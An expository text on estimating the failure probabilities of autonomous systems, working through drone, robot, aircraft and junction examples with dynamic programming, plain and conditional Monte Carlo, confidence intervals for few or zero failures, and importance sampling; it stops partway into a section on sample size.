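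Two systems with the same failure probability can fail in different ways. Suppose a drone flies for 100 steps past a wall 45 metres to one side. At each step, a gust moves it sideways by a random distance drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre. The gusts are independent, and the drone does not correct its course. It crashes if it has drifted at least 45 metres towards the wall by the end.

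The total drift has a standard deviation of √100 = 10 metres, so a crash requires a drift of at least 4.5 standard deviations, which has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

A single gust of 45 metres would be enough. So would 100 gusts of 0.45 metres each. For independent Gaussian noise, the logarithm of the density falls by half the sum of the squares:

- One gust of 45 metres lowers it by ½ × 45², or about 1,012.
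- Ten gusts of 4.5 metres lower it by ½ × 10 × 4.5², or about 101.
- One hundred gusts of 0.45 metres lower it by ½ × 100 × 0.45², or about 10.

The last route is by far the most likely, because for a fixed total the sum of squares is smallest when all the gusts are equal. As with any long run, the most likely failure is not a typical one. In a typical crash the gusts vary about as much as usual, but their average has shifted by a little under half a standard deviation, so about two-thirds of them push towards the wall instead of the usual half.

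No single gust in such a run would attract attention, because a gust of at least 0.45 metres towards the wall occurs about one time in three in ordinary flight. An alarm that responds to violent gusts would probably stay silent until the crash, while one that tracks the total drift could give plenty of warning.

Now suppose the wall is gone, but any gust above 5.4 standard deviations breaks a rotor. The probability of such a gust is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ at each step, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ over 100 steps. That is almost the same failure probability as before, but a failing run now consists of ordinary gusts and one very large one. Tracking the drift would not help, and the engineer needs a stronger rotor.

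Many mild gusts are the most likely route to the wall only because extreme values are rare under a Gaussian distribution. Suppose that the first drone also has a 1 in 10 million chance, at each step, of a motor fault that throws it 80 metres towards the wall. Over 100 steps, the probability of a fault is about 10⁻⁵, three times that of a crash from gusts alone. Roughly three-quarters of crashes would then start with a motor fault, but a tester who recorded 1,000 flights would have only a 1% chance of seeing a fault. The tails of the distribution can therefore determine how a system fails, and they are usually the part with the least data.

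Most real controllers also push back against disturbances, so the timing of a disturbance matters. In the pendulum example, the method of Delecki and colleagues learned to push the pendulum in the direction it was already leaning. An equal push the other way would have helped the controller.

### Working backwards from failure

The robot has more than 10³⁶ possible runs of 100 steps, too many to add up the probabilities of the failing ones one by one. But many runs reach the same situation at the same step, and from then on they have the same chance of failure. For example, if the robot faces a blocked path with ten steps to go, its chance of crashing is the same however it got there.

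Let vₖ(s) be the probability of failing within the next k steps, starting from state s. If s is a failure, vₖ(s) = 1. If s is not a failure and no steps remain, v₀(s) = 0. In all other cases,

vₖ(s) = ∑ p(s′ | s) vₖ₋₁(s′), summed over every next state s′

Here p(s′ | s) is the probability of the next state, averaged over all possible sensor readings and actions. The formula multiplies the probability of each next state by the risk from that state, so one can start at the end of the run and work backwards. This is an example of dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and reusing the answers.

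From a clear path, the robot's next state is clear with probability 0.999 and blocked with probability 0.001. From a blocked path, it goes with probability 0.0199 and then collides with probability 0.1, which makes 0.00199 in total. Otherwise the path clears. The recursion is therefore

vₖ(clear) = 0.999 vₖ₋₁(clear) + 0.001 vₖ₋₁(blocked)

vₖ(blocked) = 0.00199 + 0.99801 vₖ₋₁(clear)

| Steps left | Risk from a clear path | Risk from a blocked path |
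|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.990 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 1.990 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.990 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 3.978 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.992 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 1.789 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.006 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 1.968 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.184 × 10⁻³ |

The row for two steps matches the sum of the two failing runs, and the row for 100 steps matches the calculation from hazards. Computing the whole table takes 200 small updates. If the starting state is random, μ is the average of v_T(s₁) over the possible starting states.

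The same calculation gives the risk for every starting state. *Policy Validation* uses this to compare two ways of advising a pilot about an approaching aircraft. One is the best available strategy, and the other is a simple rule that gives advice whenever the aircraft are less than 50 metres apart in height and less than 30 seconds from meeting. Maps of the collision probability show that the simple rule is much riskier, especially when the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 5 metres per second, the other aircraft is below it and more than 20 seconds remain. This is partly because the rule ignores vertical speed. An overall collision rate would also show that the rule was worse, but it would not identify the starting states where the difference is greatest.

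One can also run the calculation forwards, as *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* does when it updates fault-mode probabilities along a path. This is convenient for a single starting point, but it doesn't give the risk from other starting points.

In control theory, the probability of ever entering a given set of states is called probabilistic reachability, and the probability of staying inside a set is called invariance. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) shows that the probability of reaching an unsafe state is 1 minus the probability of staying among the safe ones. Using the best or worst action at each step of the paper's recursions gives the lowest or highest risk that any controller could produce.

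Besides the Markov property, the recursion requires that one can recognise a failure from the state. For example, if a run counts as a failure after two near misses, the state must include the number of near misses so far.

### Generating only failing runs

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) proves that a tester who knows v can also use it to generate only failing runs, each with exactly its probability given that a failure occurs.

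They assume that disturbances supply all the randomness, so that the state s and the disturbance x together determine the next state s′. To keep the notation short, let s also include the number of steps left. In place of the usual distribution of disturbances, d(x | s), the tester draws from

q(x | s) = d(x | s) v(s′) / v(s)

This makes a disturbance more likely if it leads to a riskier state. The new probabilities add up to 1 because the recursion defines v(s) as the sum of d(x | s) v(s′) over all disturbances.

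The proof takes only a few lines. Consider a run that starts in s₁ and ends in s_{N+1} after N disturbances. Under the new distribution, its probability is

∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) v(sₜ₊₁) / v(sₜ) = [v(s_{N+1}) / v(s₁)] ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ)

Every v between the first and the last appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they all cancel. With a fixed starting state, v(s₁) is the failure probability μ. If the run ends in failure, v(s_{N+1}) = 1, so its probability is p(τ)/μ, which is the failure distribution. If the run ends safely, v(s_{N+1}) = 0, so its probability is zero. When the starting state is random, the tester must also draw it with probability p(s₁) v(s₁)/μ.

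When two steps remain and the path is clear, this method makes the path certain to become blocked. The camera then misses the obstacle in 50.3% of runs, and in the rest the robot ignores a correct report, exactly as in the failure distribution. With 100 steps left, the method raises the chance of a blockage at the next step only from 0.1% to about 1.1%, because a crash can still happen much later, so most of a long failing run looks normal.

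Anyone who knows v already knows μ and has no need to estimate it. The method is still useful because even a rough approximation of v can produce many failures, and a tester can correct for the approximation by weighting the runs.

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer tested this on a simulated car turning left at a junction while another car approached. At each step, the other driver behaved normally with probability 0.976. Otherwise the driver sped up, slowed down, switched the turn signal on or off, or changed their mind about turning. Plain simulation produced collisions in 0.8% of runs, while the reweighted disturbances produced them in 16.7%. With an exact v, every run that started where a collision was possible would have ended in one.

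Choosing all the disturbances equally often also increased the collision rate, to 5%, but it made the other driver behave very strangely. The disturbances in those collisions had an average log-likelihood of −5.3, compared with −0.66 for the reweighted method and −0.31 for plain simulation. The reweighted method therefore found more collisions than equal sampling did, and more realistic ones.

### Too many states

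The recursion needs a value for every state, and the number of states grows very quickly with the number of cars. In the junction example, each car has one of 15 positions, 15 speeds, two lanes and two turn-signal settings, for 900 combinations. Two cars have 900², or 810,000, joint states, and five have about 6 × 10¹⁴.

Positions and speeds are also continuous, so the sum in the recursion becomes an integral that usually has no exact solution. The common approach is to divide the state space into cells and treat all the states in a cell as the same. Schmid and Lygeros did this for a robot that has to reach a corner of a 50 by 50 metre room without hitting a wall. At each step, the robot turns in a chosen direction, with some error, and then moves 3 metres. Calculating 20 steps on a laptop took 90 seconds with 100 × 100 cells and 4 seconds with 25 × 25 cells. These times are manageable for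 two dimensions, but each extra dimension at the finer resolution would multiply the number of cells by 100.

Rare failures are also hard to estimate from simulations. Schmid and Lygeros simulated each combination of cell and action 1,000 times to estimate where the robot was likely to go next. That is enough for their question, because the errors in direction are large and common, but it is too few for the robot on the path, which meets a new obstacle once in 1,000 steps on average. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 simulated steps from a clear path would include no obstacle, and the recursion would then compute a crash probability of zero for a robot on a clear path.

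**Linear programming** offers another way to calculate v. A linear program finds the smallest or largest value of a sum, subject to a list of linear inequalities. For a fixed controller, one can look for the values with the smallest total that satisfy

vₖ(s) ≥ ∑ p(s′ | s) vₖ₋₁(s′)

for every state and step, with v equal to 1 for failures and never negative. The solution is the same v that the recursion gives. Any other values that satisfy the inequalities are at least as large as the true ones, so even a poor solution provides a safe upper limit on the risk. Schmid and Lygeros prove the corresponding results for the probability of staying safe.

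This lets us approximate v as a sum of a few smooth, bell-shaped functions instead of storing a value for each cell. The inequalities must still hold everywhere, however, and checking them at randomly chosen states gives only a probabilistic guarantee. The method was also slow in the room example, taking about an hour and a half for 20 steps with 20 × 20 functions. It generally gave a higher probability than the grid did that the robot would reach the corner safely. Schmid and Lygeros acknowledge that linear programs are no more efficient than the ordinary recursion. The main benefit of linear programs is that they offer a different way to analyse the problem.

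**Abstraction** replaces a complicated part of the system with a small table of probabilities. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, studied an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. No recursion could go through all the possible images, so the researchers grouped the distances into five ranges and the directions into three. They then used 11,108 images to count how often the network output each range for each true one. When the aircraft was pointing to one side, for example, the network output the correct direction 52% of the time and "straight ahead" 38%.

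These counts supply the observation model p(o | s), and the rest of the system is simple enough to calculate the failure probability exactly. The program PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within 30 steps. A second program, which allowed for the uncertainty in the counts by calculating a range for the failure probability, could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

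The table also assumes that the network's errors at successive steps are independent given the aircraft's position, although a shadow on the taxiway could cause several errors in a row. It also assigns zero probability to any mistake that did not occur in the 11,108 images. For example, 2,101 of the images came from an aircraft pointing to one particular side, and the network never classified any of them as pointing to the opposite side. That mistake may still be possible, but Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a formal proof could rule it out.

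A more cautious table gives a range for each probability. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) uses such ranges, then collects 1,000 runs to check whether they fit the environment where the system operates. Wider ranges are more likely to fit, but they allow worse outcomes, which weakens the safety guarantee.

**Scene decomposition** divides the traffic instead. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer applied it to a junction with five cars, calculating the risk of a collision between the car under test and each of the other four separately. This requires solving four problems with 810,000 states each, instead of one with 6 × 10¹⁴. A neural network then learned from simulations of the full scene how much weight to give each of the four answers in each state. It also learned its own estimate for cases in which none of the four was much use.

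Collisions occurred in 22.2% of the resulting runs, compared with 0.11% in plain simulation. In one collision, an approaching driver switched on the turn signal but continued straight ahead, and the car under test pulled out too early. Seven options for each of four drivers give 2,401 combinations at every step, so the researchers allowed only one driver to act at a time, which left 28. The simulations therefore could not produce collisions that require two drivers to do something unusual at the same moment.

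## Counting failures in ordinary simulated runs

When a system has too many states for the recursion, a tester can still run the simulator many times and count the failures. Statisticians call this plain, or crude, Monte Carlo. The tester draws N independent runs from p(τ), counts the number K that fail, and estimates the failure probability as

μ̂ = K / N

where the hat marks an estimate. The average of μ̂ over many repetitions of the whole experiment is exactly μ. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, so the method works as well for a junction with five cars as for the robot, and the system under test can remain a black box. The difficulty is the number of runs it takes when failures are rare.

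### The cost of precision

Give each run a score of 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score averages μ. Its square also averages μ, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so its variance is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ). Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N, and the square root of the result is the standard error. Dividing that by μ gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − μ) / (Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ) when μ is small

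Since Nμ is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and so about 100/μ runs. For the robot, whose failure probability over 100 steps is 1.97 × 10⁻⁴, that is about 508,000 runs. Halving the error requires four times as many runs.

In *Rare event simulation*, Tuffin considers an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, which takes a billion runs on average to occur once. Estimating its probability to within 10% takes 10¹¹ runs, or about 3,200 years if each run takes one second. A thousand computers would cut this to a little over three years, but the engineers would probably have changed the software many times by then.

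A standard error of 10% is also fairly loose, since the usual 95% interval extends almost two standard errors, or nearly 20%, either side of the estimate. By Tuffin's formula, an interval of only 10% either side takes about 384/μ runs.

### Three collisions in 10,000 runs

*Policy Validation* applies the method to its best strategy for avoiding an approaching aircraft. Three of 10,000 simulated encounters ended in a collision, which gives an estimated collision probability of 0.0003. The standard error was 0.000173 and the relative standard error was 0.578. Plotted against the number of runs, the estimate is very jagged because it jumps at every collision and then falls slowly until the next one. The estimate of how often the system gives advice settles much sooner because advice is common.

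The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. *Policy Validation* reports that here it runs from −3.94 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.39 × 10⁻⁴, which includes negative probabilities. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately Gaussian. With only three failures, that approximation is poor. The failure count can't fall below zero but can easily be several more than expected, so its distribution is lopsided, while the interval is symmetric.

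Cutting off the negative part would still leave the upper end unreliable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often such intervals contain the true probability. For a true probability of 0.005, the nominal 95% interval does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% of the time with 592. After exactly one failure in N trials, the interval's upper end is about 2.96/N, which drops just below 0.005 when N passes 591. The interval then lies entirely below the true probability in every test with exactly one failure, which is about 15% of tests.

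The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids the Gaussian approximation. Its upper end is the value of μ at which three or fewer collisions would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end is the value at which three or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. For small μ, the number of failures nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = Nμ, so the upper end solves

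e^(−λ) (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6) = 0.025

which gives λ = 8.77, or μ = 8.8 × 10⁻⁴. The corresponding equation for the lower end gives λ = 0.62, or μ = 6.2 × 10⁻⁵. The collision probability is therefore somewhere between about 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁴. The upper end is 14 times the lower one, which is a fair picture of how little three collisions can tell us.

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
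| Textbook | −3.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Exact | 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Wilson | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ |

The exact interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever μ and N are. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" because the actual rate is often well above 95%, and for small samples they prefer either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval still uses a Gaussian approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of μ instead of from the estimate. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution for what the tester believed about μ before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, also recommend both for language-model tests with up to a few hundred questions.

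The upper end of the interval matters most for safety. Here the three better methods agree on it, while the textbook method's upper end is more than a quarter lower. The exact interval's guaranteed coverage is a good reason to prefer it for rare failures, since Brown and colleagues show that the Wilson interval's coverage can drop to about 84% when μ is close to 0.18/N. When the Wilson interval misses μ in that case, though, it is too high, which is the safer direction.

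### When nothing fails

If no run fails, the estimated failure probability and its standard error are both zero, so the textbook confidence interval shrinks to the single point zero. Tuffin notes that this is the usual result of simulating a rare event directly. But a system with a small failure probability can easily complete N runs without failing by chance.

The probability of no failures in N independent runs is (1 − μ)ᴺ. The largest μ that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

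(1 − μ)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 − μ) is close to −μ for small μ, gives μ ≈ −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to the statistician James Hanley and recommend it to surgeons. Even with 20 cases it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%. (The exact interval of the previous section leaves 2.5% at each end, which would give 3.7/N. The rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.)

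Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. For an autonomous system, showing that μ is below 10⁻⁹ takes three billion runs without a failure, or about 95 years at one second each. That is much less than the 3,200 years needed to measure μ, because ruling out high values takes fewer runs.

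N runs without a failure can't rule out an average of three failures in the next N. A company whose robots make a million runs a day could finish a million clean simulations and still have to allow for an average of three crashes a day.

### What a clean record leaves open

The bound of 3/N is a worst case, so it can mislead when used as an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest estimating the rate as 2/(5N). In one of their examples, a hospital had two complications in about 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.004. It then began checking each tube by X-ray and had no complications in the next 125 insertions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.024, which provides no evidence of improvement, while their formula gives 0.0032, which suggests a small improvement. But at the old rate, 125 insertions would have gone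 without a complication about 61% of the time, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

Bounds also become more pessimistic when an engineer combines them. If a crash requires two independent faults, and neither has occurred in 1,000 trials, multiplying their upper bounds gives 9 × 10⁻⁶. The crash probability would be that high only if both true rates were near their limits. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire when the bound is used in a later decision, and recommends a full Bayesian distribution based on what is already known. The choice of prior then has a large effect because there are no observed failures to outweigh it. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound is again about 3/N. With the Jeffreys prior, another common choice for representing no prior knowledge, it is about 1.9/N.

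A clean record is also evidence only about the distribution from which the runs were sampled. If the simulator never generates low sun, a million clean runs provide no evidence about crashes caused by glare. The record also doesn't automatically apply to the next version of the software.

A crash during testing doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. To show with 95% confidence that a robot crashes in fewer than 1 in 5,000 runs, a tester needs about 15,000 runs without a crash. A robot that crashes in exactly 1 in 5,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing this test. One that is ten times safer still has about a 26% chance of crashing at least once and failing.

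### Runs that share their randomness

These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester splits 10,000 runs evenly across ten computers but starts every computer's random number generator from the same seed. All ten computers then produce the same 1,000 runs. If none of these runs fails, the correct bound is 3/1,000 rather than 3/10,000. If one fails, the tester counts it ten times.

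Partial sharing is harder to notice. If the runs come in groups of m, and the scores of any two runs in a group have correlation r, the variance of μ̂ is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent runs. With 100 runs under each simulated weather pattern and a correlation of only 0.05, this factor is about six, so 10,000 runs give about the same precision as 1,700 independent ones.

Bowyer and colleagues study a similar problem in reading tests for language models, where several questions concern one passage. A standard correction estimates the correlation from the results and widens the interval. In their simulations, the corrected intervals still contained the true value too rarely when there was little data. The correction also does nothing if no run fails, because every term in it is then zero.

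Using the same seeds for two versions of a system can help when comparing them. If both versions face the same gusts and sensor errors, much of the luck affects them equally, so the estimated difference between their results is often more precise. Separate runs of one version still need different seeds.

### Starting conditions chosen by hand

Testers often start runs in situations that look interesting, which changes the quantity they are estimating. A robot that starts in front of a blocked path has a failure probability of 2.18 × 10⁻³ over 100 steps, about 11 times as high as one that starts on a clear path. In the aircraft example, the 10,000 runs began 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet. When *Policy Validation* started runs 20 seconds before, plain simulation produced 246 collisions in 50,000 runs, a rate about 16 times as high. Both rates may be correct, each for its own starting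 point. Hand-picked starts can just as easily make a system look safer than it is, for example if the tester doesn't think of the situations in which it fails.

A tester who knows how common each starting situation is can correct for this by estimating the risk in each one separately and averaging the estimates with weights p(s₁). In stratified sampling, the tester uses the same idea to reduce the error, deciding in advance how many runs to take from each part of the distribution. Alban, Darji and colleagues use this method in *Efficient Monte Carlo methods for estimating failure probabilities* for problems such as the safety margins of nuclear power plants.

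### Stopping at the first failure

A team looking for bugs will naturally stop when it finds one. If the first failure comes on run N, 1/N overestimates the failure probability μ on average. Its mean is μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ), which for the robot is about 8.5 times the true value, because an occasional early crash gives a very large estimate. The uncertainty from a single failure is also large, with a 95% interval for μ that runs from 0.025/N to 3.7/N, a factor of almost 150.

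Waiting for a larger number of failures works much better. A tester who stops at the 100th failure gets a relative error of about 10% without knowing μ beforehand, and the bias of the simple estimate 100/N is only about 1%. Jegourel, Sun and Dong discuss more elaborate schemes, in which the tester fixes the error and confidence level in advance and decides during the test when to stop. They note that existing schemes are conservative and so use more simulations than necessary.

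Extending a pass-or-fail test after a failure causes a related problem. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a road test for automatic emergency braking in which a car must cover a set distance without braking unnecessarily. If it does so even once, it fails, and the testers may not extend the distance to make up for it. A test planned from the start to allow one failure needs 4.74/μ runs instead of 3/μ. If a tester plans for none, sees one, and only then extends the test to the longer length, a system exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

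Starting a new test after every failure is worse, because the team will eventually get a test with no failures even if its changes don't improve the software. If the failure probability is exactly at the limit, this takes 20 attempts on average, so a report of the final test should also include the number of earlier attempts.

### Replacing a rare outcome by its probability

Much of the computation in plain simulation goes into sampling rare events whose probabilities the tester already knows. For example, the robot's chance of a collision at a blocked path is 0.0199 × 0.1 = 0.00199, so a simulator that draws the outcome at random will usually produce no collision. The tester can instead add 0.00199 to the run's score each time the robot visits "blocked" with at least one step left, and ignore the collisions when scoring, though a collision still ends the run. The estimate of μ is the average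 score across runs.

This is conditional Monte Carlo. It gives the right answer on average because a run can contain only one collision, so μ is 0.00199 times the sum over all steps of the probability of being at a blocked path.

A run of 100 steps includes about 0.099 such visits on average, or about one visit in every ten runs. The precision now depends on the number of visits, and 100 visits give a relative error of about 10%.

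| What the tester adds up | Runs for 10% error |
|---|---|
| 1 for each collision | 508,000 |
| 0.1 each time the robot goes on a blocked path | 50,800 |
| 0.00199 for each visit to "blocked" | 1,010 |

The saving is a factor of about 1/0.00199, or 500. Replacing a single random outcome with its conditional probability never increases the variance, because it removes one source of randomness and leaves the average unchanged. A score that adds up many such probabilities needs more care, because the visits might cluster. The robot's visits are rare and almost independent, so the saving is nearly the full factor of 500.

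One could go back another step and add 0.001 × 0.00199 for every clear step that has at least two steps after it. Almost no randomness would remain, but the calculation would be nearly the same as the recursion.

The method requires the tester to know the relevant factors of p(τ). The 0.00199 figure combines the observation model, the policy and the transition model. If the policy is a neural network that the tester can only run, its chance of going on a blocked path may be unknown. But the 0.1 comes from the transition model, which the simulator's designers wrote, so the tester can still use the middle row of the table and save a factor of ten.

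If no one knows the factor, a separate experiment can sometimes estimate it. Betschinske and colleagues discuss splitting the rate of a failure into the rate of a triggering event and the probability of failure given that event. For emergency braking, the trigger might be a false prediction of a collision, which only sometimes makes the car brake. Both parts are uncertain, but multiplying their bounds, each at 97.5% confidence, gives a combined bound with at least 95% confidence. Finding enough data for the second part is difficult. Betschinske and colleagues consider running the new software on recordings from older cars, but this could bias the result unless the false predictions are distributed the same way in both sets of data.

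The useful probability may also take too much computation to work out. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes the probability of each. But the chance that a half-written output will end in failure is a sum over every possible continuation, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. GPT-2 Small, an early model with 50,257 possible tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences.

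## Reweighting runs drawn from a riskier distribution

Conditional Monte Carlo reduces the variance of plain simulation, but it still draws runs from p(τ), so the simulated robot still spends nearly all its time on clear paths. Importance sampling instead draws runs from a distribution in which hazards are more common, then weights each failing run to correct for the change.

Let q(τ), the proposal distribution, be the distribution of runs in the riskier world. Multiplying and dividing by q(τ) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

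μ = ∑ p(τ) = ∑ q(τ) [p(τ) / q(τ)], summed over every failing run τ

The ratio w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ) is the importance weight. The right-hand side is the average, over runs drawn from q, of a score that equals w(τ) for a failing run and 0 for a safe one. The tester therefore draws N runs from q and estimates

μ̂ = (1/N) ∑ w(τᵢ), summed over the runs that failed

If a particular crash is 1,000 times as likely under q as in real operation, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

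### Changing only the disturbances

Computing a weight seems to require p(τ), which includes factors for the sensors, the policy and the physics. A tester with a black-box simulator may know none of these. Delecki and colleagues avoid the problem by changing only the disturbances. At each step, they draw x from a proposal q(x | s) instead of the nominal distribution d(x | s), and let the simulator do everything else as usual. The density q(τ) is then the same product as p(τ), with q(xₜ | sₜ) in place of d(xₜ | sₜ) at every step. The factors for the start, the sensors, the policy and the physics appear in both, so they cancel:

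w(τ) = ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

The tester chose both of the remaining distributions, so they can compute the weight even if the system under test is a neural network whose inner workings are unknown. If the tester also changes the distribution of initial states, the weight needs one more factor, p(s₁)/q(s₁).

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is μ, as long as q(τ) is above zero for every failing run that can occur under p. Safe runs don't need to meet this condition because they score zero. Making q too aggressive can easily break the condition. For example, if the simulated camera misses every obstacle, the simulation will never produce the crashes in which the camera reports an obstacle correctly and the robot ignores the report.

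The best possible proposal is the failure distribution, where q(τ) = p(τ)/μ for every failing run. Every weight then equals μ, so a single run gives μ exactly. But computing this q requires already knowing μ, so practical methods look for a proposal close to it.

### The robot in a riskier world

The robot has two ways to crash within two steps, and they are almost equally likely. Suppose a tester raises the chance of a clear path becoming blocked from 0.001 to 0.1, and the chance of the camera missing an obstacle from 0.01 to 0.5. The tester doesn't change the policy, so the robot still ignores 1 in 100 correct reports.

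| | Obstacle missed | Obstacle seen but ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under p | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Probability under q | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | 0.0198 |

The first weight is (0.001/0.1) × (0.01/0.5), and the second is (0.001/0.1) × (0.99/0.5).

A thousand runs from q will contain about five crashes from missed obstacles, and there is a 95% chance that they will contain none from an ignored report. In that case, the estimate is about 5 × 0.0002/1,000 = 10⁻⁶, or half the true risk. In the other 5% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 0.0198 raises the estimate to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the true risk. The method is unbiased, so the estimates average to the true risk, but hardly any individual estimate is close to it.

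The tester would have little reason to suspect this. From five crashes with equal weights, the tester would estimate a relative standard error of about 45%, but the true error is about 220%. With 10,000 runs, the estimated error falls to about 14%, yet there is still a 61% chance that no run contains an ignored report.

The solution is to make ignored reports more common too. If the robot ignores half of all correct reports, the weight of that crash falls to 0.000396, close to the other crash's weight of 0.0002. This requires some control over the policy's randomness, such as the random number that decides whether the robot brakes.

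### Scarce failures and uneven weights

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Let r be the share of runs under q that fail. Then

Var(μ̂) = (μ²/N) [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first term in the brackets measures how scarce failures are under q. The second measures how uneven their weights are. Here χ² is the chi-square divergence between the failure distribution and q restricted to failing runs:

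χ² = ∑ p(τ | failure)² / q(τ | failure) − 1

It is zero if q preserves the relative probabilities of all the failing runs, and large if q makes some of them much too rare relative to the others. The robot's proposals show how the two terms trade off.

| What the tester makes more common | Share of runs that fail | Scarcity term | Unevenness term | Runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain simulation) | 1.99 × 10⁻⁶ | 502,512 | 0 | 50 million |
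| Blocked paths | 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,024 | 0 | 502,000 |
| Blocked paths and camera misses | 5.05 × 10⁻³ | 197 | 4,802 | 500,000 |
| Blocked paths, camera misses and ignored reports | 7.5 × 10⁻³ | 132 | 16 | 15,000 |

Raising the camera's error rate as well as the number of blocked paths produces 25 times as many crashes but has almost no effect on precision. It may even do harm, because the extra crashes make a bad estimate look reliable. Raising only the number of blocked paths usually produces no crashes in 1,000 runs, so the tester knows that the test was too short. Changing all three probabilities reduces the relative variance of a single run from about 5,000 to about 150.

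### Long runs

The weight of a run is a product with one factor per step, so small mismatches compound. Under q, the weights average 1 over all runs, safe and failing, so their second moment (the average squared weight) measures how widely they vary. If the steps are independent, the second moment for a whole run is the product of the second moments for each step. Shifting a Gaussian disturbance by about 0.22 standard deviations at each step gives a second moment of 1.05 per step and 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, over 200 steps.

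If those 200 disturbances don't affect whether the run fails, shifting them multiplies the number of runs needed by about 17,000 without making failure any more likely. A proposal for long runs therefore has to leave most of the randomness unchanged and alter only the disturbances that affect failure, at the times when they affect it.

When the failure itself limits the weights, the growth is much less harmful. Take the drone that flies for 100 steps past a wall 45 metres away, with gusts that have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Shifting every gust by 0.45 metres towards the wall gives a second moment of about 6 × 10⁸ over all runs, which looks hopeless. But the weight depends only on the total drift, D:

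w(τ) = exp(10.125 − 0.45 D)

Every crash has a drift of at least 45 metres, so no crash has a weight above 4 × 10⁻⁵. The runs with enormous weights are those in which the drone drifts away from the wall, and they contribute zero to the estimate. About half the runs crash, and the relative variance of one run is only about 5. About 510 runs therefore give a relative error of 10%, whereas plain simulation would need 29 million.

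This proposal centres the disturbances on the most likely failure. Li, Reimann and colleagues analyse this classic strategy in *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) and prove that its relative error still grows as failures get rarer, though slowly. For example, moving the drone's wall from 45 to 90 metres reduces the crash probability from 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁹ but only doubles the relative variance. Their improved proposals also account for how the boundary between safe and failing runs curves around the most likely failure. They tested these proposals on a small system with 4,000 random inputs per run, for events with probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³.

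Such results rely on strong assumptions. The boundary must be smooth, the tester must know how small changes in the disturbances affect the outcome, and a single most likely failure must dominate all the others. A pendulum that can fall to either side violates this last condition. Li and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to verify when there are many random inputs, and if it fails, the method can do worse than plain simulation.

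### How many runs are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a rule for the number of runs that doesn't rely on the variance. Imagine drawing a run from the failure distribution and computing

ℓ(τ) = p(τ | failure) / q(τ)

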